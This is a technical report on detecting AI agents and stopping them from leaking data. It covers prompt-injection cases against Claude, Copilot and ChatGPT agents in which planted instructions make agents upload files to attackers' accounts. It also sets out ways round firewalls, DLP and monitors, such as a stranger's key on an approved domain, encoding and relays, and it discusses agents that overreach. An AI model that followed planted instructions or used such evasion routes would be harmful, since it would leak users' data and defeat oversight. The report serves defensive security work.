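Both rules raised false alarms about the three twins and "npm install". The false alarms about the twins were inevitable because the twins were built to match agents that the rules detect. The "npm install" result is more informative because nobody designed that command to resemble an agent. On the same laptop, outside the staged workloads, the any-process rule also flagged VS Code and explorer.exe, the program that runs the Windows desktop.

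Both rules also missed an agent that used a model on the same machine, which needs no outside connection, and one that controlled a browser instead of a shell. The interpreter rule missed another that ran under a renamed copy of Node.js.

Agent Detector's perfect score makes it look better than it is, as the authors acknowledge. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. In another five runs with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12. The authors had also corrected the program after seeing it fail on five of these workloads, so those five are no longer an independent test. The sample is also small. The 95% confidence interval for precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 0.74 to 1.00 for Agent Detector and 0.39 to 0.91 for the interpreter rule. These intervals overlap, so the test doesn't establish which is more precise.

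The twins in the test may not fully meet the definition of a twin. They match on everything the two rules check, but behaviour (β) also includes the volume of traffic, and a page of package data from PyPI is probably larger than a rejection message from Anthropic. The experiment therefore shows that two simple rules fail, but the general claim rests on the definitions.

### When the service is hard to identify

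Most of Agent Detector's failures happened because it could not identify which service a program was using. Anthropic publishes an address range reserved for its API, so a connection to that range is easy to identify. Four other providers in the test shared their addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector relied on the DNS cache, a temporary list in Windows of recently looked-up site names and their addresses.

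Entries in this cache lasted between one and five minutes. In each of three runs, a connection to each of the four providers stayed open for six minutes while Agent Detector scanned every 15 seconds. It identified the provider in 168 of 288 scans and never after 295 seconds. In normal use it scans once an hour, so it would usually miss an agent that keeps one such connection open all day.

Detection also depends on timing, even when the address is easy to identify. One synthetic agent called Anthropic every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. Agent Detector reported it in 15 of 40 scans run at random moments. The agent was connected during only 18 of the 40 scans, so in most of the misses there was no connection to find.

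In separate robustness tests, Agent Detector missed three agents completely. One ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan. Another ran inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine built into Windows, whose processes the host does not list. The third reached its model through a relay, an intermediate server, that was missing from Agent Detector's catalogue of services. Both behavioural rules flagged this third agent. Behavioural rules can therefore find agents that use an uncatalogued service, but they will also flag ordinary software that behaves the same way.

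### Timing as a fingerprint

Canale and Soulis say they did not test richer behavioural features. A model's reply usually arrives in many small pieces as the model generates it, and an agent tends to run its next command soon after the reply ends. There is no reason to expect either pattern from an ordinary script. Both patterns belong to β, so the twin argument does not rule out a behavioural detector that uses them to separate real agents from real scripts.

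Research on encrypted traffic suggests such a detector could work. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) reports that timing and volume alone were enough to distinguish agent behaviours. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) combined 168 features, including the size, timing and order of packets, and scored about 96% at identifying the model that produced the traffic.

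Timing is less stable than a name. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a study of agents that operate web browsers, timing was the strongest clue to which model was in control. But random delays between actions made the study's classifier much worse at identifying the model until the researchers retrained it on delayed data. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compared six web agents and found that request timing depended mostly on how the agent system was built, and could drift with the task or website. A catalogue of names also needs regular updates, but it is easier for an analyst to correct a wrong entry than to correct a drifting classifier.

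A perfect fingerprint would still only reveal which agent or model is running, not whether it is misbehaving.

### Two runs of one approved agent

Canale and Soulis judge an agent by whether the organisation has authorised the tool. This report extends their work to misbehaviour by authorised tools, which their paper does not cover.

In the running example, the agent sends the configuration file to the company's build server in case A and to the model provider in case B, so the identity of the receiving service distinguishes the two cases. That difference disappears if the developer in case A instead asks the agent to upload the file to the company's own account with the model provider so that later sessions can use it, and company policy allows this. In case B, the planted instruction makes the same agent upload the same file to the same provider, but with a stranger's key.

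Call the authorised run *s* and the leak *t*. The agent can use the same tool in both, send the same number of bytes and take the same time. Then

β(*s*) = β(*t*) and ι(*s*) = ι(*t*), so *x*(*s*) = *x*(*t*).

Any detector that uses only the footprint must give both runs the same verdict, even if it uses identity as well as behaviour. A defender can tell ordinary behavioural twins apart by adding ι, but here the footprint already includes ι, and it is the same for both runs.

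Agent Detector would report both runs as an approved tool that is currently active. Microsoft Defender's inventory has the same limitation. It lists each type of agent once per user and device, according to Microsoft's *local agent discovery overview*. If one user runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on a device, the inventory contains one entry, which would cover both obedient and hijacked sessions.

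Whether the stranger's key counts as a kind of identity, and so whether ι differs, is partly a matter of definition. Canale and Soulis define identity as the names of software and services, whereas a key identifies a customer of the service. Agent Detector records that a variable holding a key exists but, to protect privacy, never records its value. A defender can widen the definition to include keys, but then has to collect the key values that the detector was designed to leave out.

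### Account, content and instruction

The defender therefore needs information from outside the footprint, such as the account that receives the file, the content that passes through the agent, or the instruction the user gave. The table compares the authorised upload with three kinds of misbehaviour that could leave the same footprint.

| | Case B: planted instruction | Overreach: the agent uploads the file unasked | Deliberate misuse: the developer wants a private copy |
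|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving account | A stranger's | The company's, as in the authorised run | The developer's own |
| Uploaded file | The same | The same | The same |
| Text the agent read | Includes the planted instruction | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Developer's request | Fix the build | Fix the build | Upload the file to a private account |

The simplest way to recognise case B is to check which account receives the file, if the defender can find out which account a key belongs to. But an unfamiliar account is weak evidence of theft. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* claims that employees sign in to coding agents with personal accounts on company machines. The company is promoting a product that finds such accounts, but if the claim is right, many unfamiliar accounts will belong to staff. Checking the account also does not reveal overreach,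 because the file goes to the company's own account.

Content generally helps more than it does in this example. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on 605 benign and 3,797 attacked agent sessions. In the attacked sessions, the attacker had changed what the agent sent to its tools, what the tools returned, or both. Zavrak measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attacked session higher than a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. A detector that received mainly tool names and response lengths had an AUROC of 0.64. The same type of detector reached 0.917 when given the text of the requests and responses.

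Some of that improvement may be an artefact. All the attacked sessions came from one language model and the benign ones from eight, so the detector could have learned that model's writing style, as Zavrak acknowledges. The results also varied greatly with the type of attack. When the attacker changed only the tool's input, such as by swapping one file path for another, the detector caught 21 of 57 attacks. Case B is similar, because the request differs from the authorised one only in its key. A content detector would probably have a better chance of catching the planted instruction in the package's documentation, if it could examine everything the agent read.

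The developer asked for an upload only in the authorised run, so the request distinguishes that run from both case B and overreach. But as *AgentTracer* (2026) points out, a request usually describes a high-level goal, and legitimate work may require operations that the user never mentioned. For example, a developer who asks for a working build doesn't list the files the agent may open. *AgentTracer* therefore combines the request with a knowledge base of supporting operations to work out what the user has authorised. That knowledge base could reasonably include uploading settings to a build server, in which case an agent that did this unasked would pass the check.

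*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) tested another way to supply the missing context. Its monitor receives a profile of the agent's purpose, permitted workflows and limits, along with the user's request and a record of the run. It achieved an AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 84.3% for a monitor given the request and the record but no profile. A competing monitor that treated the user's request as defining what was authorised reached 90.9%. The profile therefore seems to improve detection beyond what the user's request allows.

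The test included only 97 benign runs, compared with 10,439 attacked ones, so it is weak evidence about false alarms. A profile is most useful for an agent with a narrow job. Any upload of a password file is suspicious if the agent's purpose is to read invoices, but a general coding agent may have good reasons to handle configuration files every day.

Comparing an agent's actions with the developer's request does not reveal deliberate misuse, because the agent does what the developer asked. The defender would have to compare the request itself with company policy.

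### Is real misbehaviour ever an exact twin?

The example depends on two runs matching in every observable detail, but real runs rarely match that closely. A hijacked agent usually has to do something extra, such as reading another file or making another connection, which a sensitive detector might flag. This is a good objection, and some experimental evidence supports it.

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 sessions of Claude Code, including benign runs and runs with tampered tools, planted instructions or malicious requests from the user. They logged the agent's system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data. Typical benign and attacked sessions looked very similar. The median session of each kind started 7 programs and contacted 11 outside addresses.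 The differences were mostly in extreme sessions. At the 99th percentile, attacked sessions made 23,453 calls to start a program, compared with 63 for benign ones.

Large numbers of this kind come from noisy attacks. The counts most closely related to sending data out were similar even at the 99th percentile, where attacked sessions made 251 calls to send data and contacted 41 outside addresses, compared with 241 calls and 40 addresses for benign sessions.

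Detectors that combined many features did much better than any single count would suggest. For attacks in which the agent read credentials directly, ten detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.882 from system calls alone, and 0.978 when they were also given information about the conversation and the available tools. For attacks that redirected data to another network address, the average rose from 0.794 to 0.871 with the same added information. Most of the attacks in this collection therefore differed at least slightly from normal work.

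However, the collection favours detectable attacks. Of the 141 malicious designs, 14 leave no sign in either the system calls or the application's records, for example because they hide data in blank spaces. King and colleagues did not count these sessions as attacks when scoring the detectors, so a detector that flagged one would have lost points. The data thefts also used reserved test addresses as destinations, which a working agent has no reason to contact. In case B, the agent contacts its usual provider instead.

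Attackers can also try to make their actions look normal. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (2018) describes "mimicry" attacks on older detectors, in which an intruder pads a malicious sequence of system calls with harmless ones or keeps it short enough to escape notice. An attacker who plants an instruction for an agent has an easier task, because the agent carries out the theft with the tools it uses for everything else. When an agent overreaches, no attacker is disguising its actions, but it still uses its ordinary tools.

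The extended argument proves that some leaks cannot be detected from the footprint, but not that they are common. How common they are depends partly on how many services an agent may upload files to. If a company shortens that list, more leaks will have to go to a service the agent does not normally use, which will change the footprint.

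## Why firewalls and content filters let the data through

A short list of permitted services helps only if the firewall can identify where a file is going. When an agent uploads a file over an encrypted connection, the firewall can usually read the name of the service but not whose account receives the file. In case B, a planted instruction makes the agent use a stranger's access key to upload a password file to the agent's own model provider, which the company has approved.

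### What a firewall can read

An upload over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, begins with three steps that a network observer can partly read.

1. The laptop looks up the service's name, such as api.anthropic.com, in the domain name system (DNS) and gets a numerical address. If the laptop uses the company's DNS server, that server can log the name.
2. The laptop opens a connection to the address, normally on port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic. The firewall reads both addresses and the port.
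3. The laptop sends a greeting called the ClientHello, which usually includes the server's name in readable form. A machine that hosts several websites needs the name so that it can present the right certificate.

The two sides then agree on keys and encrypt the rest. The firewall can still count bytes and measure timing, but it can't see which function of the service the agent is using, or read the access key or the file.

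Even the parts of the traffic that a firewall can read may be uninformative. The address may belong to a content-delivery network, which serves many unrelated websites from the same machines, and the name may be that of an intermediary. Canale and Soulis describe aggregators such as OpenRouter, which resells hundreds of models through one service, and relays, which pass requests to a provider from whatever domain the relay's owner chooses. A user can often switch an agent to an aggregator or relay by changing one setting, and the firewall then reads the intermediary's name instead of the provider's.

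*TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard that hides the name as well. It encrypts the greeting under a public key the server publishes, so an observer can read only the name of the hosting company's front server. If the laptop also encrypts its DNS lookups, the firewall may have little more than the address of a content-delivery network.

These gaps matter most when a company is looking for agents it has not approved. They matter little in case B, because the firewall would allow the connection even if it could always read the provider's name.

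### A domain is not an account

Egress control usually relies on an allow-list of approved domains. A model provider serves all its customers at the same domain, and the access key in each request identifies the customer's account.

A destination is therefore a pair (*d*, *a*), where *d* is the domain and *a* is the account. Let *D* be the set of approved domains and *P* the set of approved pairs. The company wants to allow an upload only if (*d*, *a*) ∈ *P*, but the firewall can test only whether *d* ∈ *D*. In case B,

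*d* ∈ *D* but (*d*, *a*) ∉ *P*.

Suppose an agent uploads a company's file to a storage provider using a stranger's key. The firewall allows the connection because the provider's domain is on its list of approved domains. The provider confirms that the key is valid and stores the file in the stranger's account. The stranger then downloads the file to a computer outside the company's network. Both the firewall and the provider have applied their rules correctly. The firewall doesn't identify the key's owner, and the provider has no reason to think that the holder of a valid key is uploading someone else's file.

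### Files sent to another customer's account

In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a demonstration of this attack on Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. Claude could run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access. The default network setting was called "Package managers only", but it also allowed connections to Anthropic's API. Rehberger planted instructions in a document. When a user asked Claude to summarise the document, Claude saved the text of an earlier conversation to a file and uploaded it through the API to Rehberger's account. Each upload could be up to 30 MB.

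Claude refused many versions of the planted instructions, partly because they contained a visible access key, but Rehberger eventually found one that worked reliably. He reported the problem on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, but acknowledged on 30 October that it should not have. Its documentation at the time advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly.

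A company would have had trouble detecting this upload even with a better firewall, because the upload started in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers, not on the user's laptop, and did not pass through the company's network.

The gap still existed in January 2026, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In its demonstration, a user connected a folder of property documents and uploaded a file with hidden instructions. Cowork then sent a loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers to PromptArmor's test account. The virtual machine blocked nearly all other destinations. Cowork did not ask for approval, though a user who expanded the record of the command could have read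 the request, including the account's key.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration. In a separate test, Opus 4.5, a stronger and more resistant model, also sent customer records to an attacker's account.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the company's account of the same weakness in Cowork. The proxy that controlled outgoing traffic let the files through because they were going to Anthropic's API, an approved destination. Anthropic had thought of its allow-list as a filter on destinations but now considers it a "capability grant", because approving a domain also approves every function the domain offers. Anthropic had approved the API for model calls, which also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account.

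Anthropic fixed this by putting another proxy inside the virtual machine. The proxy decrypts traffic to the API and accepts only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use someone else's key. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer.

The fix works because Anthropic controls both the virtual machine and the token. A coding agent that runs directly on a laptop has no such boundary unless someone adds one. As with other isolated agents, EDR on the host cannot see inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

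These demonstrations prove that the route worked but not that criminals used it. Real thefts by this route would be hard to count, because a log of destinations would record them as ordinary use of an approved service.

### EchoLeak and approved services that forward data

An approved service can also pass data on to a destination that the company never approved. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an example, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security firm Aim Security found. An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. The browser fetched the image automatically, sending the data as part of the request.

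Microsoft had limited which sites Copilot's web page could load images from. The list of allowed sites had 29 distinct entries, nearly all of them Microsoft services, and did not include the attacker's server. But one entry covered a Teams service that would fetch other web addresses on request. The browser contacted Teams, which the list allowed, and the Teams service then fetched an address on the attacker's server.

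Ravia also describes a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing files and building internal sites. The list allowed every address ending in sharepoint.com, including those of other Microsoft customers, so an attacker could use their own SharePoint site. This route was less dangerous because the employee first had to accept an invitation to the site.

The employee would have had little chance of noticing the theft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the theft looked like a broken link or image, and that the planted instructions told Copilot not to mention the email. A firewall between the employee and the internet would probably have recorded only a browser contacting Teams.

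Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Customers did not have to do anything, but Ravia knew of no administrator setting they could have used to prevent the attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection as a weapon to take data from a production AI system. That wording is too strong, because EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

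In a related demonstration called ShadowLeak, researchers connected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to a Gmail inbox and planted instructions in an email. The agent found sensitive messages and sent their contents from OpenAI's servers to the researchers' website, bypassing the user's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the theft could be missing from both the user's browser and the company's endpoint records. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

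### When sensitive data changes form

DLP tools check the content instead of the destination, so in principle they could stop a file from reaching a stranger's account on an approved domain. Many of their rules look for data with a recognisable form. A rule for payment cards might look for 16 digits that pass the Luhn checksum, which doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. A valid number gives a total divisible by 10. The standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30, so it passes.

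An agent can easily change the form without losing the information:

- If it *encodes* the number in Base64, a common way of writing data as text, the result begins "NDEx" and no longer contains 16 digits.
- If it *splits* the number into two messages of eight digits, neither message matches the rule.
- If it *summarises* a customer file as "most of the accounts in the north are behind on their payments", there may be no number to match, although the sentence is confidential.

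A data loss prevention (DLP) tool can decode Base64 and reassemble some split messages, so better engineering can partly address encoding and splitting. Summaries of sensitive data are harder to catch, because detecting them requires working out what a sentence reveals. Agents summarise as part of their normal work, so an attacker does not need to ask for anything unusual.

*How to Detect AI-Mediated Data Exfiltration in the Cloud* (Ben Naim, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which a support agent emails a summary of 2,400 customer records to an outsider. The message is 28 kilobytes, below the size threshold of the data loss prevention (DLP) tool, and leaves through the approved email service. At less than 12 bytes per record, it could not contain full copies. The article explains how data can get past DLP but has no test data on how often this happens, and Ben Naim's company, ARMO,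 sells behavioural monitoring as an addition to DLP.

This argument is harder to make for the failing build, because in cases B and C the agent sends the configuration file unaltered. A rule can match some cloud keys by their fixed prefix, but other passwords are arbitrary strings that it can detect only through clues such as the word "password" nearby.

Even a rule that detected passwords perfectly would have trouble with traffic to the model provider. The provider receives the text of every file the agent reads, so the password reaches it in case A too. A rule that covers this traffic interrupts the repair the developer asked for, but one that exempts the provider misses case B.

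In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that encryption is only part of the difficulty with agents on scientific supercomputers, because the upload itself looks plausible unless the defender compares it with the agent's task.

### What each control would stop

The table shows how the main controls handle the failing build, assuming the file is small and unaltered, the content rule recognises the password, and the provider can restrict access keys by account. Case A is legitimate, so blocking it is a false alarm.

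| Control | A: build server, as asked | B: approved provider, stranger's account | C: public paste site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decryption alone | Allowed | Allowed, but the key is readable | Allowed, but the text is readable |
| Decryption and a content rule that covers the provider | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Decryption and a content rule that exempts the provider | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
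| Account-restriction header | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed |
| Allow-list without paste sites | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Daily volume limit | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

No single row gives the right answer in all three cases. An account-restriction header combined with a shorter allow-list does, if the assumptions hold.

### Decrypting traffic at a proxy

To decrypt traffic, a proxy must impersonate the service the laptop is connecting to. The laptop would normally reject the proxy, so the company first installs its own certificate on the laptop. In the setup that Microsoft's *Enable TLS inspection* describes for one product, an administrator creates the certificate, writes a policy and assigns it to users.

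Some programs reject the company's certificate even after this. The ChatGPT desktop and mobile apps use certificate pinning, which means they accept only certificates on their own list. OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that a company must add its certificates to that list and distribute the change to its devices. Exempting an app from decryption is easier, but the company is then again unable to inspect that app's traffic.

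Decryption also concentrates risk in the proxy, which handles employees' passwords, access keys and private messages in readable form. A careless logging policy could store them all in one place. An attacker who got into the proxy could steal this data without hijacking an agent.

In case B, the proxy helps mainly because it can read the stranger's key. But it has no record of which customer the key belongs to, so a team would have to keep a current list of every key the company uses. The provider already has that information.

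### Headers that restrict a service to the company's accounts

An account-restriction header is a line that the company's proxy adds to each outgoing request, listing the identifiers of the company's approved accounts. The provider refuses the request if the account it uses isn't on the list.

Anthropic's version applies to the Claude website, the desktop app, API keys and the tokens that programs get when a user logs in, according to *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*. If a request uses an account outside the list, Anthropic returns an error with the code "tenant_restriction_violation". In case B, the stranger's key would trigger this error before Anthropic accepted the file. The error would also give the security team something to investigate, which the successful upload would not.

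The proxy has to replace any header already in the request, not just add one when there is none. Otherwise a hijacked agent could supply a header that approves the stranger's account.

Several other large services support similar restrictions. The table draws on the providers' documentation and an August 2026 Microsoft guide reproduced in Entra Diff's *How to configure custom HTTP headers in Global Secure Access* (2026). Microsoft's feature for adding the headers was still in preview then.

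| Service | What the company can restrict | Conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic organisations, including their API keys | Enterprise plans and organisations that use Anthropic's developer console |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT workspaces | The header applies only to chatgpt.com, and use without logging in needs a separate block |
| GitHub | GitHub enterprises | Microsoft's guide includes the addresses of GitHub's API and Copilot |
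| Google Workspace | Approved company domains | Applies to addresses under google.com |
| Google Cloud | Organisations that own cloud resources | Devices that the company manages |
| Slack and Dropbox | Slack workspaces and Dropbox teams | Separate headers for each service |

The difference between Claude and ChatGPT matters for coding agents because OpenAI tells administrators to apply its header only to chatgpt.com, whereas programs with an API key normally connect to api.openai.com. Following those instructions would therefore not stop case B if the agent used OpenAI's API. OpenAI also lets API customers limit which network addresses their account accepts requests from. This helps if someone steals the company's key and uses it elsewhere, but not in case B, where the account belongs to a stranger who controls that setting.

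In cloud storage, the account making a request can differ from the account that owns the destination. A developer's approved account might have permission to write to a stranger's storage. Data Center Knowledge's *Multi-Tenant and Cross-Tenant Threats in Google Cloud and Beyond* warns that such writes remain possible even with restriction headers. Google Cloud, however, describes a check on the organisation that owns the resource, which should stop such a write if it passes through the company's proxy. A buyer should therefore ask which of the two accounts a provider checks.

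The headers require decryption, so they share its drawbacks. They also work only for traffic that passes through the proxy, as Anthropic notes for the government version of Claude. A laptop on home Wi-Fi needs software that sends its traffic through the proxy. An agent on a provider's servers, as in ShadowLeak, sends its requests from outside the company's network.

Employees who use personal accounts for work will lose access to them. Companies often buy the feature for this reason, and it would stop a developer who told an agent to upload a file to a private Claude account. It would not stop an agent from overreaching within the company's own accounts, or from using an approved GitHub account to post a password in a public snippet.

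### Shorter allow-lists

A shorter allow-list can stop case C without decryption if the firewall can identify the paste site. An internal test at Anthropic shows why such a block is useful. In February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Because the employee had entered the prompt, a monitor that compared the agent's actions with the user's request would have found no conflict. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, such as egress controls and blocked folders, would reliably stop such an attack.

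The same test would have been harder to stop if the prompt had named an approved service and included an outsider's API key for it. A company cannot remove the model provider from its list of approved services, because the agent needs the provider to work.

A firewall or filter that decrypts traffic can allow some functions of a service and block others, for example by allowing model calls but refusing file uploads. Such a rule could have stopped the upload in PromptArmor's demonstration, which started on the user's computer, but not the one in Rehberger's, which started on Anthropic's servers. It would also block employees' legitimate uploads, and the company would have to review its rules whenever the provider added a function.

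Microsoft has a preview product that applies this idea to agents' connections to tools through the Model Context Protocol. Administrators can allow or block traffic by server and type of request (Entra Diff, *Configure Global Secure Access MCP firewall to secure Model Context Protocol traffic*, 2026). The product also needs decryption. In case B, the agent could upload the file to its provider without using the protocol, so these rules would not apply.

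A shorter allowlist also blocks some legitimate work. Developers regularly need a new package source or documentation site, and if approval takes days they will look for a way around the firewall. A list for each type of agent is more practical than one for the whole company, because an agent that processes invoices needs far fewer destinations than a coding agent.

### Volume limits

A volume limit caps how much data an agent may send. Li and colleagues include such limits, which they call egress budgets, in AEGIS, a monitoring system for supercomputers. AEGIS gives each agent a profile of permitted files, destinations, tools and data volumes, and can slow down or stop an agent that goes outside its profile.

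AEGIS detected all four types of attack that Li and colleagues implemented. Using only its profiles, without its signatures for known attacks, it detected 75%. The profiles cover much more than volume, so neither figure shows how well an egress budget works alone.

If an agent may send *L* bytes a day and its normal work uses *u*, an attacker can take up to *L* − *u* bytes without exceeding the limit. Each model call usually repeats much of the earlier conversation, so a coding agent that makes 200 calls of 200 kB each sends 40 MB a day. Stealing a 2 kB configuration file adds 0.005% to that, which is too little for any usable limit to catch. A limit could still catch the theft of a large database or several 30 MB uploads.

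Volume limits suit agents with small, regular outputs. In Ben Naim's example, the support agent's normal emails are 200 to 800 bytes, so a 28-kilobyte message is at least 35 times the usual size. A limit of two kilobytes per email would have stopped it, although an attacker could send a shorter summary or divide the data among several emails. Li and colleagues consider hijacked agents that work together, where one leaves data in a shared folder and another sends it out. A company that sets a separate limit for each agent would need to add up the agents' traffic to notice.

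## Behavioural baselines and the problem of rare events

A behavioural baseline replaces a fixed volume limit with a statistical profile of what an agent, user or machine normally does, and the detector raises an alert when activity departs from it. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes this method, anomaly detection, as treating everything unusual for the subject as suspect. Nobody has to list the harmful actions beforehand, so in principle the method can catch an agent that misuses its legitimate permissions.

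### Unusual and harmful are different things

An anomaly is an event that is improbable given the baseline, whether or not it is harmful. Harmful events can easily be probable given the baseline, and those are not anomalies.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) recorded every command, file and network connection of an agent and of the programs it started. In one example, OpenAI's Codex, running on an open-weight model, had to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. It passed all the tests in each of three runs. In two runs it looked up titles in three scholarly databases. In the other, the main database returned only loose matches, so the agent also searched Bing, DuckDuckGo and another database, and ran the download program curl 32 times. A detector trained on the two similar runs would have flagged a new program and three new destinations, although the agent was only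 being thorough.

A baseline would flag the paste-site upload in case C of the failing build if the agent had never used such a site before. But the alert would contain much the same information as one about the bibliography search, namely that this agent contacted a website for the first time.

Case B has the opposite problem. The upload to the stranger's account is harmful but, in every respect that a typical baseline measures, ordinary.

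### How to build a baseline

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for records of agent behaviour, baselines and alerts. It is an internet-draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it expired in October 2026 without becoming a standard. It contains no test results, but it is more specific than most product descriptions about the choices a baseline involves.

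The designer has to choose whose behaviour to profile. On a laptop, the logs record both the developer's and the agent's activity under the developer's name, so a profile of the user mixes the two. Profiling the agent alone requires records that identify it, but agents often work under several identities. Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a July 2026 white paper from a SIEM vendor, gives the example of an agent that appears as "API_KEY_12345" when it calls GitHub, as "svc-agent-bot" when it logs in to a database, and as an email address when it sends a message. A detector that treats these as three entities learns three profiles, each covering only part of the agent's job.

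The baseline tracks quantities called features. Sharif's minimum set includes events per minute, the mix of event types, the number of different tools, the tokens (units of text that a model processes) or computing time that each task uses, the hours at which the agent works, and how concentrated its payments are among recipients. The set has no field for network destinations. Implementers may add one, and would need to in order to detect exfiltration.

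A baseline also needs a time window. A short window lets the baseline adapt quickly to new work, while a long one makes it harder to shift. Sharif's draft requires both, and recommends 24 hours and 90 days. It also compares each agent with a peer group of agents that share a purpose, a role or the same software.

Finally, the detector turns a departure from the baseline into a score and compares it with a threshold. Beznosov (2012), in *Intrusion Detection*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the simplest version. If a feature has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the score of a new value *x* is

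*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*.

About 95% of normally distributed values lie within two standard deviations of the mean, and 99.7% lie within three. Suppose the coding agent from the volume-limit example averages 40 MB a day with a standard deviation of 8 MB, and the detector alerts when a day's total is more than three standard deviations above the mean, or 64 MB. Uploading the 2 kB file raises that day's total by 0.00025 standard deviations.

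Real activity often doesn't follow a normal distribution, as Beznosov warns, so some detectors take their threshold directly from the data. *AegisUI* (2026), which looks for manipulated user interfaces in agent systems, trains a neural network to reconstruct benign examples and measures how badly it reconstructs new ones. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the errors on benign training data, so the detector will flag about 5% of later benign data if it resembles the training data. *AegisUI* also tested Isolation Forest, a standard method that looks for points far from the others, and found that it missed manipulations that changed only one or two button labels.

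Sharif's score runs from 0 to 1 and combines event rate, event type, tool choice and peer behaviour, with weights that each implementer chooses. With any score, a lower threshold catches more misbehaviour but raises more false alarms. *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework for multi-agent systems, lets the user choose the threshold. How much this choice matters depends on how rare misbehaviour is.

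### The arithmetic of rare events

Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the share of harmful requests that raise an alert, and *f* the share of harmless requests that raise one. Bayes' theorem then gives the share of alerts that are true:

P(harmful | alert) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Suppose a company's agents make 10 million requests a day, 10 of them harmful. The detector catches 99% of harmful requests and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which sounds excellent. Each day it raises

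0.99 × 10 = 9.9 true alerts and 0.001 × 9,999,990 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

Only about 0.1% of the alerts are true. If an analyst spends five minutes on each, a day's alerts take more than 800 hours to review.

A better detection rate hardly helps, because even a detector that caught every harmful request would add only 0.1 true alerts a day. What matters is the false-alarm rate. Half the alerts are true when *dp* = *f*(1 − *p*), so the company needs

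*f* = 9.9 / 9,999,990 ≈ 0.00000099,

or about one false alarm per million harmless requests. That is a thousand times lower than the rate it started with.

Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in 2000. Ignoring how rare an event is when interpreting an alarm is called the base-rate fallacy. His example was a small office whose computers produced a million audit records and had two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of the alarms would be true. If the detection rate fell to 70%, 58% would still be true. But at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be true, even with perfect detection.

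Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate at most about half the alarms being false, and studies of operators in power stations and paper mills led him to think even this was generous. He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by how well it suppresses false alarms, and that its false-alarm rate should be judged against the expected number of intrusions. The anomaly detectors whose results he reviewed had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high for his example.

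### Requests or sessions

The result depends on what the detector counts. Axelsson called this the unit of analysis problem and left it for later work. Suppose the 10 million requests belong to 50,000 sessions of 200 requests each, and the 10 harmful requests fall in 10 different sessions. Then one session in 5,000 is harmful, compared with one request in a million. The table shows the results for different units at the same 99% detection rate.

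| What the detector judges | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true | False-alarm rate at which half would be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each request | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,010,000 requests |
| Each session as a whole, with 10 harmful sessions | 9.9 | 50 | 17% | 1 in 5,050 sessions |
| Each session as a whole, with all 10 harmful requests in one session | 0.99 | 50 | 1.9% | 1 in 50,500 sessions |
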